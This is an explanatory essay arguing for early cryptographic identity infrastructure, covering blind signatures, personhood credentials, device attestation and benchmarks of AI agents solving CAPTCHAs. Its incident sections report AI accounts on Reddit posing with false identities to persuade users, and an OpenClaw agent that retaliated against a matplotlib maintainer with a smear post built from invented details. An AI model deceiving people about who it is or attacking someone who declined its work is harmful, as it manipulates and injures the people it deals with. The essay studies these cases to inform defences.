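# Making the internet robust to AI agents: the case for building cryptographic identity infrastructure early

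## The argument for building early and the ideas it needs

Cryptographic identity infrastructure consists of shared systems that let people, organisations and software prove things about themselves over a network, for instance that a message came from a particular sender or that an account belongs to a real person. The internet has such systems for websites but largely lacks them for the people and programs that visit. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that take actions online, such as browsing, posting or buying, with little step-by-step human direction. They make this gap matter more because they can imitate most of the signs websites have used to tell people from machines. Some researchers conclude that work on the missing systems has to start well before such imitation becomes routine.

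### A network without an identity layer

The internet's underlying protocols deliver data between numbered addresses. An address identifies a point of connection but doesn't show whether a person, a company or a program is using it. Cameron (2005), an identity architect at Microsoft, described what developed in place of an identity layer as a "patchwork of identity one-offs" in *The Laws of Identity*. Every service had to devise its own workaround for finding out whom it was dealing with.

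Online services mostly guessed whether a user was human. Renée DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (2026) describes how platforms relied on distorted-text puzzles, hidden scoring of mouse movements and demands for a phone number. Phone numbers served as a signal only because they were harder to get in bulk than email addresses, until virtual numbers made them easy to get too. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made the case for building early prominent, sorts the signals now in use into five families, each with its own weakness.

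| What the service looks at | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | CAPTCHAs, detection of unusual browsing | Capable AI can imitate it |
| Willingness to pay | Paid subscription, credit card on file | Shuts out poorer users; profitable fraud can absorb the cost |
| Content | Watermarks in AI-generated material | Adversaries can alter the output; misses AI accounts that only repost what people wrote |
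| Appearance and documents | Selfie with a driving licence, video call | AI can fake both; the service collects sensitive data |
| Identifiers | Email address, phone number, hardware key | One person can get several |

Cameron attributed the lack of a proper identity layer mostly to differing interests. Companies regard their customer relationships as assets and would rather run a poor system of their own than a good one outside their control. Governments have different needs, and users abandon whatever they dislike. Cameron saw no chance of extending any one country's solution across all borders. Cameron also warned in the same paper that without an identity layer the internet would begin to lose acceptance for commerce, but this did not happen. HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, lets a browser authenticate a site (check that it is the one it claims to be) without verifying who the visitor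 is. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) credit it with enabling an online market worth trillions of dollars. Partial fixes can achieve a lot, which is a reason to look closely at any new claim of urgency.

### Four questions

Debates about online identity tend to conflate four questions: whether a user is a person, whether they are a different person from the other users, which person they are, and, when software is acting, who authorised it.

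A discussion forum swamped by automated spam only needs to know whether each user is human. The organisers of a petition need to know that each person has signed only once, since one person who signs five hundred times distorts the count as badly as a bot would. A bank needs to know its customer's legal identity. A hotel that receives a booking from an AI agent needs to know that the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has authorised the booking and will pay the bill. Proof of humanness wouldn't help the hotel, because the agent is openly a machine.

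A passport check would establish humanness, uniqueness and identity together, which makes it tempting, but it would also give the forum far more information than it needs. DiResta's rule is that users should be able to prove the most limited claim that serves the purpose. For the same reason, she treats attributes, such as being over 18, as a separate kind of claim from identity.

The newest question is authorisation. Here, delegation means a checkable, limited and revocable grant of authority from a principal to an agent. Chan and colleagues discuss part of the problem as "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it with number plates on cars and stress that the link need not be public. For example, a court might be able to learn the person's name while the hotel learns only that a real person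 is accountable.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this tie between an AI's actions and a human principal "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart as lasting entities with coherent goals. In their opening story, a home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow connection and consults models from other companies. Months later, the FBI traces an intrusion into a defence contractor's network to the house, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the change. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough to govern agents whose principals barely supervise them. The case for building early is mainly about thin identity and people.

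### One actor as many, and actions nobody answers for

A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many independent participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) defined it for networks in which strangers' computers share storage and processing. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines in case one of them cheats, but this doesn't help if one actor controls them all.

Douceur asked what members of the network could do about this without a trusted authority. They could make every newcomer perform a demanding task, such as solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member could still pass as a thousand members. Unless all the tests happen at once, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities. Members could also vouch for newcomers, but if any *q* accepted members can admit a newcomer,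 *q* colluding attackers can admit as many fake members as they like. Douceur concluded that a large system needs some authority to vouch for one identity per participant, though the authority may be implicit, like the organisation that oversees the allocation of internet addresses.

These proofs concern computers, but their logic applies fairly directly to people. A CAPTCHA is a task that consumes a resource, human attention. AI lets an attacker buy more of something like attention, while the ordinary user has only as much as before.

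When one person can run a thousand convincing agents, every system that counts participants as individuals begins to break, including public consultations, reviews and petitions. DiResta calls this "Sybil collapse". She distinguishes it from "attribution collapse", in which nobody can tell whether an agent is impersonating a person, following a person's instructions or acting on its own judgment, so no one is held responsible. Her example is an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer while its operator stayed hidden.

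The remedies for these two failures conflict. Fixing Sybil collapse requires proof that each user is a distinct person, preferably without identifying them. Adler and colleagues propose doing this with personhood credentials, digital credentials that show the holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer, the body that checks people and gives out the credentials, allows only one per person. Fixing attribution collapse requires a way to trace an action back to somebody who answers for it, which an untraceable credential deliberately doesn't provide. Fixing both means building both kinds of proof, then deciding which of them a given service may demand.

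### Keys, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. A digital signature is a value that the owner computes from a message using the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The cryptographer David Chaum, in *Security without Identification* (1985), explains the idea with a codebook that pairs each English word with another word chosen at random. The front half sorts the pairs by their first word, and the back half sorts them by their second. The owner keeps the front half and gives the back half away. To sign a message, the owner looks up each word in the front half and sends the resulting gibberish, which the recipient decodes with the back half. The recipient could reconstruct the front half of a paper book by re-sorting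 the back half, but the equivalent step with the numbers used in practice would take an infeasible amount of computation.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who the signer is or whether they are human. The blog post *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it*, written when GPT-4 was new and promoting its author's own software, points out that web servers have signatures and people do not, and proposes that people sign everything they publish. AI cannot fake a signature, as the post argues, but an AI agent can generate its own key pair in a fraction of a second and sign valid messages with it. A key becomes evidence of personhood when an issuer checks the person and signs a statement confirming the check.

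That solution creates a privacy problem. If the holder shows the same signed statement at every service, the services can match their records, and the issuer can recognise the statement it signed. Unlinkability prevents this. It means that nobody can link a credential's uses at different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. Cryptographers have two main ways to achieve it.

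One of these ideas is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. A standard illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who suspects that the balls are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while someone guessing has a one-in-two chance each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the friend is sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. The holder of a personhood credential uses a similar proof, based on numbers, to convince a service that they hold a credential with an issuer's valid signature, without showing the signature or the credential.

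### A blind signature in small numbers

The other way is the blind signature. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) introduced it for electronic money and compares it to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user seals a slip inside, the issuer signs the outside without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. The issuer can later confirm its signature but cannot tell which envelope the slip was in.

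In the numerical version, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* = 55 and the public exponent 3, and keeps the private exponent 27 secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 55. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 27th power. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which undoes the 27th power. These numbers give no security, because anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11, multiply 5 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 40, and find that the private exponent is 27, since 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Real keys use an *n* hundreds of digits long, which no publicly known method can factor in a feasible time.

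1. The user picks a token number, 12, and a blinding factor, 2, both at random, and shows the issuer neither.
2. The user cubes the blinding factor, which gives 8, and multiplies: 12 × 8 = 96, remainder 41. The issuer sees only 41.
3. The issuer checks that the user is a person who has not had a token before, raises 41 to the 27th power and returns the remainder, 46.
4. The user divides by the blinding factor: 46 ÷ 2 = 23. This is the issuer's signature on 12.
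5. A service that receives the pair 12 and 23 cubes 23, which makes 12,167. That is 221 × 55 with 12 left over, so the signature is valid.

Step 4 works because raising a product to the 27th power raises each of its factors to that power. This turns 12 into its signature, 23, and 8 back into 2, so the issuer returns 23 × 2 without ever seeing the 12.

The issuer cannot tell from its records which token came from which signing session. The records show, next to a name, that it received 41 and returned 46. Suppose services later receive two valid tokens, the pair 12 and 23 and another user's pair, 7 and 28 (28 cubed leaves 7). With a blinding factor of 37, the number 7 would also have reached the issuer as 41 (37 cubed leaves 53, and 7 × 53 leaves 41), and the issuer would also have returned 46. The entry therefore fits both tokens equally well. Chaum's general result is that for any signing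 session and any token, exactly one blinding factor makes them match. Because users choose their factors at random, every pairing is equally likely.

In *Achieving Electronic Privacy* (1992), Chaum concludes that protection against forgery depends on certain computations being hard, while anonymity depends only on the randomness of the blinding. Someone who found a way to do those computations, even with unlimited computing power, could counterfeit tokens but could not use that ability to identify the people who had spent them.

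Practical systems need some additions. A token is a number that its holder can copy, so the service has to check each one against a list of those already used. A forger can also work backwards in the toy version by choosing 23 as the signature, cubing it in the toy version's arithmetic to get 12, and claiming that 12 has a valid signature. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023), the specification that current software can follow, blocks this by requiring the signed number to have a special format that a random cube will almost never have. It also recommends adding 32 random bytes to most messages, because an issuer with a maliciously constructed key could otherwise learn something about messages that are easy to guess. It lists Google's VPN and Apple's Private Relay, which hide a user's network address, as existing uses. Blinding hides only the number, though. If only one person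 collects a token one morning and only one token is used at a service that afternoon, the timing is enough to link them.

### The argument

Adler and colleagues supply most of the argument for building early. It has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems imitate people online ever better, in what they write, in how they look and sound, and in how they act on websites.
2. They do so cheaply. The price of any given level of ability keeps falling, and anyone can download capable models and run them without the developer's supervision.
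3. The checks that services rely on fail against such systems, or hold up only by shutting people out or collecting their documents.
4. Replacements take years and need many parties. Chan and colleagues observe that an identifier for agents is useful only if others recognise it, and the same goes for a credential that no service accepts.
5. Institutions under pressure, lacking anything better, will accept either deception or invasive identification that ties a person's legal name to a record of their online activity.
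6. So building should start before the pressure peaks.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) urges the United States to treat digital identity as critical infrastructure, on a par with the electrical grid. The last two steps of the argument are much older than today's AI. Chaum warned in 1985 that the architecture of automated payment and identity systems was "already quietly being decided" and would become harder to reverse as it gathered momentum. His remedy included an agency that would compare each person's thumbprint with those on file and then give that person a single "is-a-person" signature. By 1992 he thought that pocket computers for such credentials could be widely used within a few years. Adler and colleagues proposed a similar credential in 2024.

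Premises 1 and 3 depend largely on the record of CAPTCHAs. Covert accounts and deepfake fraud test the first three premises outside the laboratory. Premise 4 is a historical claim that can be checked against the spread of web encryption, caller ID authentication and content labels. Web Bot Auth, a scheme with which agents identify themselves to websites, is a more recent test. Premise 5 depends on what institutions do under pressure, and age checks and the European identity wallet are examples. Both are also relevant to DiResta's fear that infrastructure meant to restore trust will become a system of invasive checkpoints. Her precedent is the American Social Security number, which dates from 1936. The card stated that it was not for identification, but by 1962 the tax authority had adopted the number as its taxpayer ID.

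The six steps also rest on the assumption that a working replacement that protects privacy exists. The 2024 proposal sets out what such a replacement would have to do. Idena, a network that gave each verified person one vote, and World ID, which verifies people by scanning their irises, show what happened when people built such systems. The weaknesses that AI found in existing cryptography, announced in December 2026, challenge the case for building early, because early systems may rely on mathematics that will not stay secure.

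## CAPTCHAs: tests of humanness that AI can pass

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website uses to check whether a visitor is human. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first one in 1997, according to Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, and a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name a few years later. Every CAPTCHA relies on a task that people do easily and programs do badly, so it works only while programs remain bad at that task.

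### From warped letters to hidden scores

AltaVista's visitors had to type out blurred, squiggly letters. People could read stretched or overlapping letters, but the text-recognition software of the time could not. Image grids came next. They asked people to select every square containing a traffic light or a bus, and relied on people's ability to recognise an object in any setting. Some companies then added small puzzles, such as rotating an object to match another. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes this as a retreat from perception to reasoning.

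The "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which Google introduced in 2014, instead tests for behavior that comes naturally to people. Any program can click a box, so the system analyzes how the visitor moves and types, along with information about the browser. It shows an image grid only if those signals are inconclusive.

Google's reCAPTCHA v3, from 2018, has no checkbox. It silently gives each session a score between 0 and 1, and by default a site accepts anything above 0.5. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found one of the four main bot checks on the landing pages of 35,786 out of 350,174 popular websites. Version 3 accounted for 67% of these and the older checkbox and its variants for 25%, so the typical CAPTCHA today is one that the visitor never sees. The real number of sites with such checks is higher, because many put them only on sign-up or payment pages.

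### People and machines on the same tests

Distorted text was the first type of CAPTCHA to fail. By 2014, automated tools could read it with more than 99% accuracy. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) is the most thorough comparison of humans and bots from the years before general-purpose AI agents. In the study, 1,400 online workers solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then used on popular websites, and Searles and colleagues compared their results with the best that other researchers had reported for bots.

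| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Image grid (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Image tasks (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Searles and colleagues concluded that bots could beat people on both speed and accuracy. For the image grid, this overstates the bots' speed, because their time falls within the human range. The table's human and bot figures also come from different experiments. For distorted text, the human "accuracy" is the share of puzzles on which participants agreed with each other, and ignoring differences in capitalization raises the average from 65% to 85%. A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking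 reCAPTCHAv2*, tested a bot and a human under the same conditions and found no significant difference in how many image challenges each had to solve.

Those bots were specialised programs. General-purpose AI agents, which operate a browser much as a person does, did much worse at first. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3% and the best agent, running on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Later that year Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tested three newer models on reCAPTCHA v2 for *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 passed only 28%, mostly because it took so long to reason that the challenges timed out. By early 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every instance of an animal-selection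 puzzle and 80–90% of a harder one called Bingo, in which the solver has to swap two cells to complete a row.

Success rates vary a lot around these averages. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten families of CAPTCHA in a simulator. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, 79% when the page around the puzzle was cluttered and 62% on harder versions. It almost never failed at aligning a slider but solved only 56% of puzzles that required clicking icons in the right order. Song and colleagues also tried accepting a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags matched the intended way of solving the puzzle. On the eight families where they could do this, Opus fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45%. *COGNITION* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar split across 18 real-world types of CAPTCHA. Models could already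 handle recognition but struggled with counting and clicking precisely.

Evidence on newer models is thinner and mixed, and the two cases here are too few to establish a success rate. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a transcript, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which one of its most capable Claude models faced a simple odd-one-out puzzle and kept reconsidering its answer until the challenge expired. The same month, GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026).

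A program that fails a CAPTCHA can usually try again, and one that passes 40% of the time needs two and a half attempts on average. Liu and colleagues therefore regard even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure and want the rate close to zero. Websites can't achieve that just by making the puzzles harder, because people already fail about one image grid in five, and some give up. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants quit before the end.

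Liu and colleagues present 27 new types of puzzle, many of which depend on motion or on remembering earlier steps. People solve nearly all of them, while agents solve only a few per cent. However, the team chose types that AI models did poorly on in a trial, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the next generation of agents will perform.

Invisible scoring has been harder to beat than visible challenges. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, commercial CAPTCHA-solving services passed nearly all the visible challenges they supported but averaged only 23% on reCAPTCHA v3. However, invisible scoring disadvantages people whose browsers look unusual. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at the University of Padua, told Communications of the ACM that if you want privacy, "you clear everything—and then you look like a machine". People with disabilities can also have trouble with behavioural scoring.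 This fits the third premise of the case for building early, that existing checks either fail or work by shutting people out. But traditional CAPTCHAs fail less consistently than Liu and colleagues suggest by calling them "obsolete".

### How much of the traffic is automated

Nobody can observe the whole web, so each estimate of bot traffic covers only the traffic that one company handles, and the companies with the most data sell protection against bots. One of them, Cloudflare, carries traffic for millions of websites. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). In March, he had predicted that bots would not pass 50% until the end of 2027. Imperva, a Thales-owned company that also sells bot protection, estimated in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026)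 that bots made up just over 53% of all web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024.

A third seller, HUMAN Security, reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851% in a year, though crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*).

Companies that sell bot protection benefit from high bot counts, but their counts could also be too low, since detection misses agents that imitate people well. Counting requests rather than visitors can also inflate the machines' share, because an agent comparing prices may fetch far more pages than a shopper would. These figures also include bots that openly identify themselves, such as search engine crawlers, so none of them shows how many programs are posing as people.

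Kevin Gosschalk, whose company Arkose Labs sells verification systems, told Communications of the ACM that there is so much legitimate automation that websites should stop trying to work out who is human and concentrate on preventing bad behaviour. This is sensible advice for a shop or an email provider, but it doesn't help the organisers of a petition, because a thousand fake signatures can each look genuine.

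### Vouching for the device

Privacy Pass, the first cryptographic replacement for CAPTCHAs, was originally designed to reduce how many CAPTCHAs people had to solve when browsing through a VPN or the anonymity network Tor. These people share network addresses with strangers, some of them abusive, so they used to face CAPTCHAs constantly. A group of academics and Cloudflare engineers released Privacy Pass in 2017 as a browser extension that let users solve one CAPTCHA and receive a batch of tokens to use in place of later CAPTCHAs. A technique closely related to blind signatures prevented Cloudflare from linking a used token to the visit when it was issued. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general version in 2024.

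Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use the same approach but replace the initial CAPTCHA with device attestation. The device's maker vouches that the device is genuine, normally without the user noticing.

1. A website asks the browser for a token and names an issuer that it trusts, such as Cloudflare or its competitor Fastly.
2. The iPhone or Mac prepares a token, blinds it and sends the blinded version to Apple.
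3. Apple checks a certificate stored in the device's security chip and confirms that the user's Apple account is in good standing. It can refuse a device that asks for suspiciously many tokens.
4. Apple passes the blinded token to the issuer without identifying the device. The issuer trusts Apple's check and signs.
5. The device removes the blinding and hands the signed token to the website, which checks the signature and lets the visitor in.

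Apple knows which device requested the token but not which website it is for. The issuer sees a blinded number that Apple has approved, and the website receives a valid token that it can't trace to a device.

The token shows that a genuine Apple device with a normal account requested it. It doesn't show that a person was using the device, since software can operate a real phone, or that each person has only one source of tokens. Someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop has three sources, a family may share one, and a business with a thousand phones has a thousand. Apple's limits force an attacker to buy more hardware, so this is one of the resource tests that Douceur analysed, in which the number of identities depends on the budget. A petition that accepted one token per signature couldn't even count devices, because the blinding hides whether two tokens came from the same one. Device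 attestation can make mass automation more expensive, which may be enough for a shop troubled by bots.

### Who decides which devices count

Apple's tokens met little resistance. In 2023, several Google engineers caused an uproar by proposing something similar for the whole web, called Web Environment Integrity. A website could have asked the browser for a verdict on the device and software it was running on, signed by a third party such as Google's own Play service on Android. The website would then have decided what to do with the verdict. The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake ad views, fake social media activity and cheating in games. They argued that sites already looked for such evidence by fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser from its combination of settings, and that a short verdict would reveal less.

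The objection was that the makers of the dominant devices and browsers would in effect decide what everybody else could use. A site that can demand a verdict can turn away anyone whose device doesn't get a good one, including people with a little-known browser, a home-made operating system or software modified to block advertisements, even if they are human and have done nothing wrong. Kushnir (2026), writing for a rival CAPTCHA service, quotes the charge that the proposal "creates a gated internet controlled by OS and device vendors". Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, opposed the proposal, and so did the companies behind the smaller browsers Brave and Vivaldi. The threat was more credible from Google than it had been from Apple, because few sites could turn away everyone without an Apple device, but Chrome accounted for well over half of web browsing.

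The engineers had anticipated part of this and suggested that browsers could withhold the verdict on a small, random share of visits, so that no site could require one without turning away real customers. But a bot could then pretend that its visit was one of these, so sites would still need another check. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and kept only a narrower tool for web media inside Android apps.

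Device checks came back in 2026 as part of reCAPTCHA. In certain cases, Google now replaces the image puzzle with a QR code that the visitor scans with a phone (heise online, *Google's new reCAPTCHA*). For this check, an Android phone needs a recent version of Play Services, Google's background software, which versions of Android built without Google normally lack. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Doctorow (2026) objects that companies will be able to block people who chose such versions to escape tracking and advertisements.

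Google Cloud defends the QR code as a way to prove human presence and make automated fraud "economically unviable". Google describes the check as experimental and lets anyone who can't complete it choose a visual or audio challenge instead. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is also testing a check in which visitors wave at a webcam and software analyses the hand movement, and that the same alternatives are available.

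The alternatives address the complaint about exclusion, but they weaken the check, since a bot that can solve the visual challenge doesn't need a phone. If Google removed them, the check would be harder to bypass, and people without an approved phone would lose access to every site that required the check.

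## Covert accounts, deepfake fraud and a hidden operator

CAPTCHAs test whether software can fool other software. The case for building identity infrastructure early also assumes that AI can convince people it is human, and that this is becoming routine. Recorded incidents show fairly clearly that AI can do this, but it is much harder to establish how often it happens.

### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

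Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not ask its moderators for permission.

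According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned draft, the researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three versions of the system. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of around 15 minutes.

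| Version | What the system used | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author, inferred from their Reddit history | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community style | The post, with a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The profiles covered gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, but they made no detectable difference, since the first two intervals are almost the same. The comparison with humans is less reliable than it looks, because the draft leaves out posts that were later deleted, so its percentages are based on only 478 of the 1,061 posts. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a rate of just under 8%. That is still more than twice the human rate, though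 the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Reports also differ on the number of accounts. The researchers created 34. According to Administrata, a site that reposted 404 Media's reporting, Reddit's automatic spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users. That leaves 13, which is how many still-active accounts the moderators listed publicly. A later archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

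Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed that archive in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% of the comments claimed a false identity or personal experience. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of AI's arguments and its false claims about who was making them. Human commenters who lied as freely might also have won more deltas.

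The draft reports that no user ever said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit's filters caught most of the accounts, though they may have been reacting to spam-like behaviour rather than to AI text. The models used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best available.

### Disclosure and the ethics complaint

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished. The moderators told the forum on April 26. In their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they accused the researchers of psychological manipulation. They also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

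Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. 404 Media also found that the prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

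Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried that the forum might not be able to serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people. The researchers answered that a realistic test was impossible if people knew about it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After Reddit threatened legal action, the team decided not to publish.

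The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving anyone who hadn't consented. But a downloaded copy can't show whether a live community would notice AI accounts, which is the question most relevant to online identity. The researchers could still have asked the moderators first.

A personhood credential would have made the experiment harder. If every account had needed its own credential, a handful of researchers could not have run 34 accounts. Each researcher could still have pasted AI text into a single verified account, since a person was already approving every comment. The credential also would not have exposed the invented biographies. A forum could have checked the professional licence of the account that posed as a trauma counsellor, but it could not reasonably have asked people to prove that they had been raped.

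### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In the second incident, an AI agent was open about being software. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it required every submission to involve a human who understood the changes. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. The account was run by an AI agent on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh rejected the code under the policy.

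The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how the agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

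The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with false quotations from Shambaugh, which a reporter had used AI to produce. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, since readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect, whereas nobody knew who was behind MJ Rathbun.

He asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To weed out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This simple form of authentication would show that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name.

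The operator came forward about a week after the attack but remained anonymous. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about what the operator told him. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it was doing. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that afterwards they had only told the agent to act more professionally. They left it running for six more days.

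The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole. It contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

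Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that its operator had directed it and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. His best evidence is the account's activity log, which he analyses in a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human typist very unlikely, but an operator could have sent one short instruction at any point. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent but noted that someone could easily prompt an agent to do the same thing while staying in full control.

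Similar doubts had already arisen about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where many of the viral posts came from people posing as bots, according to an article quoted in *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026). People can impersonate bots as well as the reverse, and an account without a credential proving humanness doesn't necessarily belong to a machine.

A personhood credential would have done little for Shambaugh. He already knew that he was dealing with an agent, and its operator was a real person who could presumably have obtained a credential and registered the account with it. At most, GitHub could have used the credential to stop a banned operator from opening another account. Shambaugh lacked a delegation credential linking the agent to its principal. Such a link might also have led the operator to supervise the agent more closely. But identifying the agent behind the code request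 would not have prevented the attack itself, because anyone can publish a web page without a credential.

### A video call with no real colleagues

Arup, an engineering company based in London, lost about $25.5 million in early 2024 to fraudsters who used deepfakes on a video call. DiResta mentions the case briefly, and the Hong Kong police gave a fuller account at the time. An employee in the company's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but the fraudsters then set up a video conference with deepfakes of the financial officer and several colleagues, made from publicly available recordings. The deepfakes looked and sounded right. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

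The employee was right to be suspicious, but the video call dispelled the suspicion. People have long treated seeing and hearing a colleague as a stronger check than an email, and the fraud succeeded by faking that check.

Proof of personhood would not have helped, because the criminals were people. The employee needed to know which people were on the call and whether the real financial officer had authorised the payments. A company can already check this by giving its executives private keys and having its payment system refuse any large transfer without a valid signature. The refusal has to be automatic, because an employee who has been talked out of one suspicion could be talked out of another. Even then, a thief who had taken over the financial officer's device might be able to sign. Phoning the financial officer on a number the company already had would have been simpler and would probably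 have worked too. So the case is good evidence that deepfakes can defeat an informal identity check, but weaker evidence that companies need new shared infrastructure.

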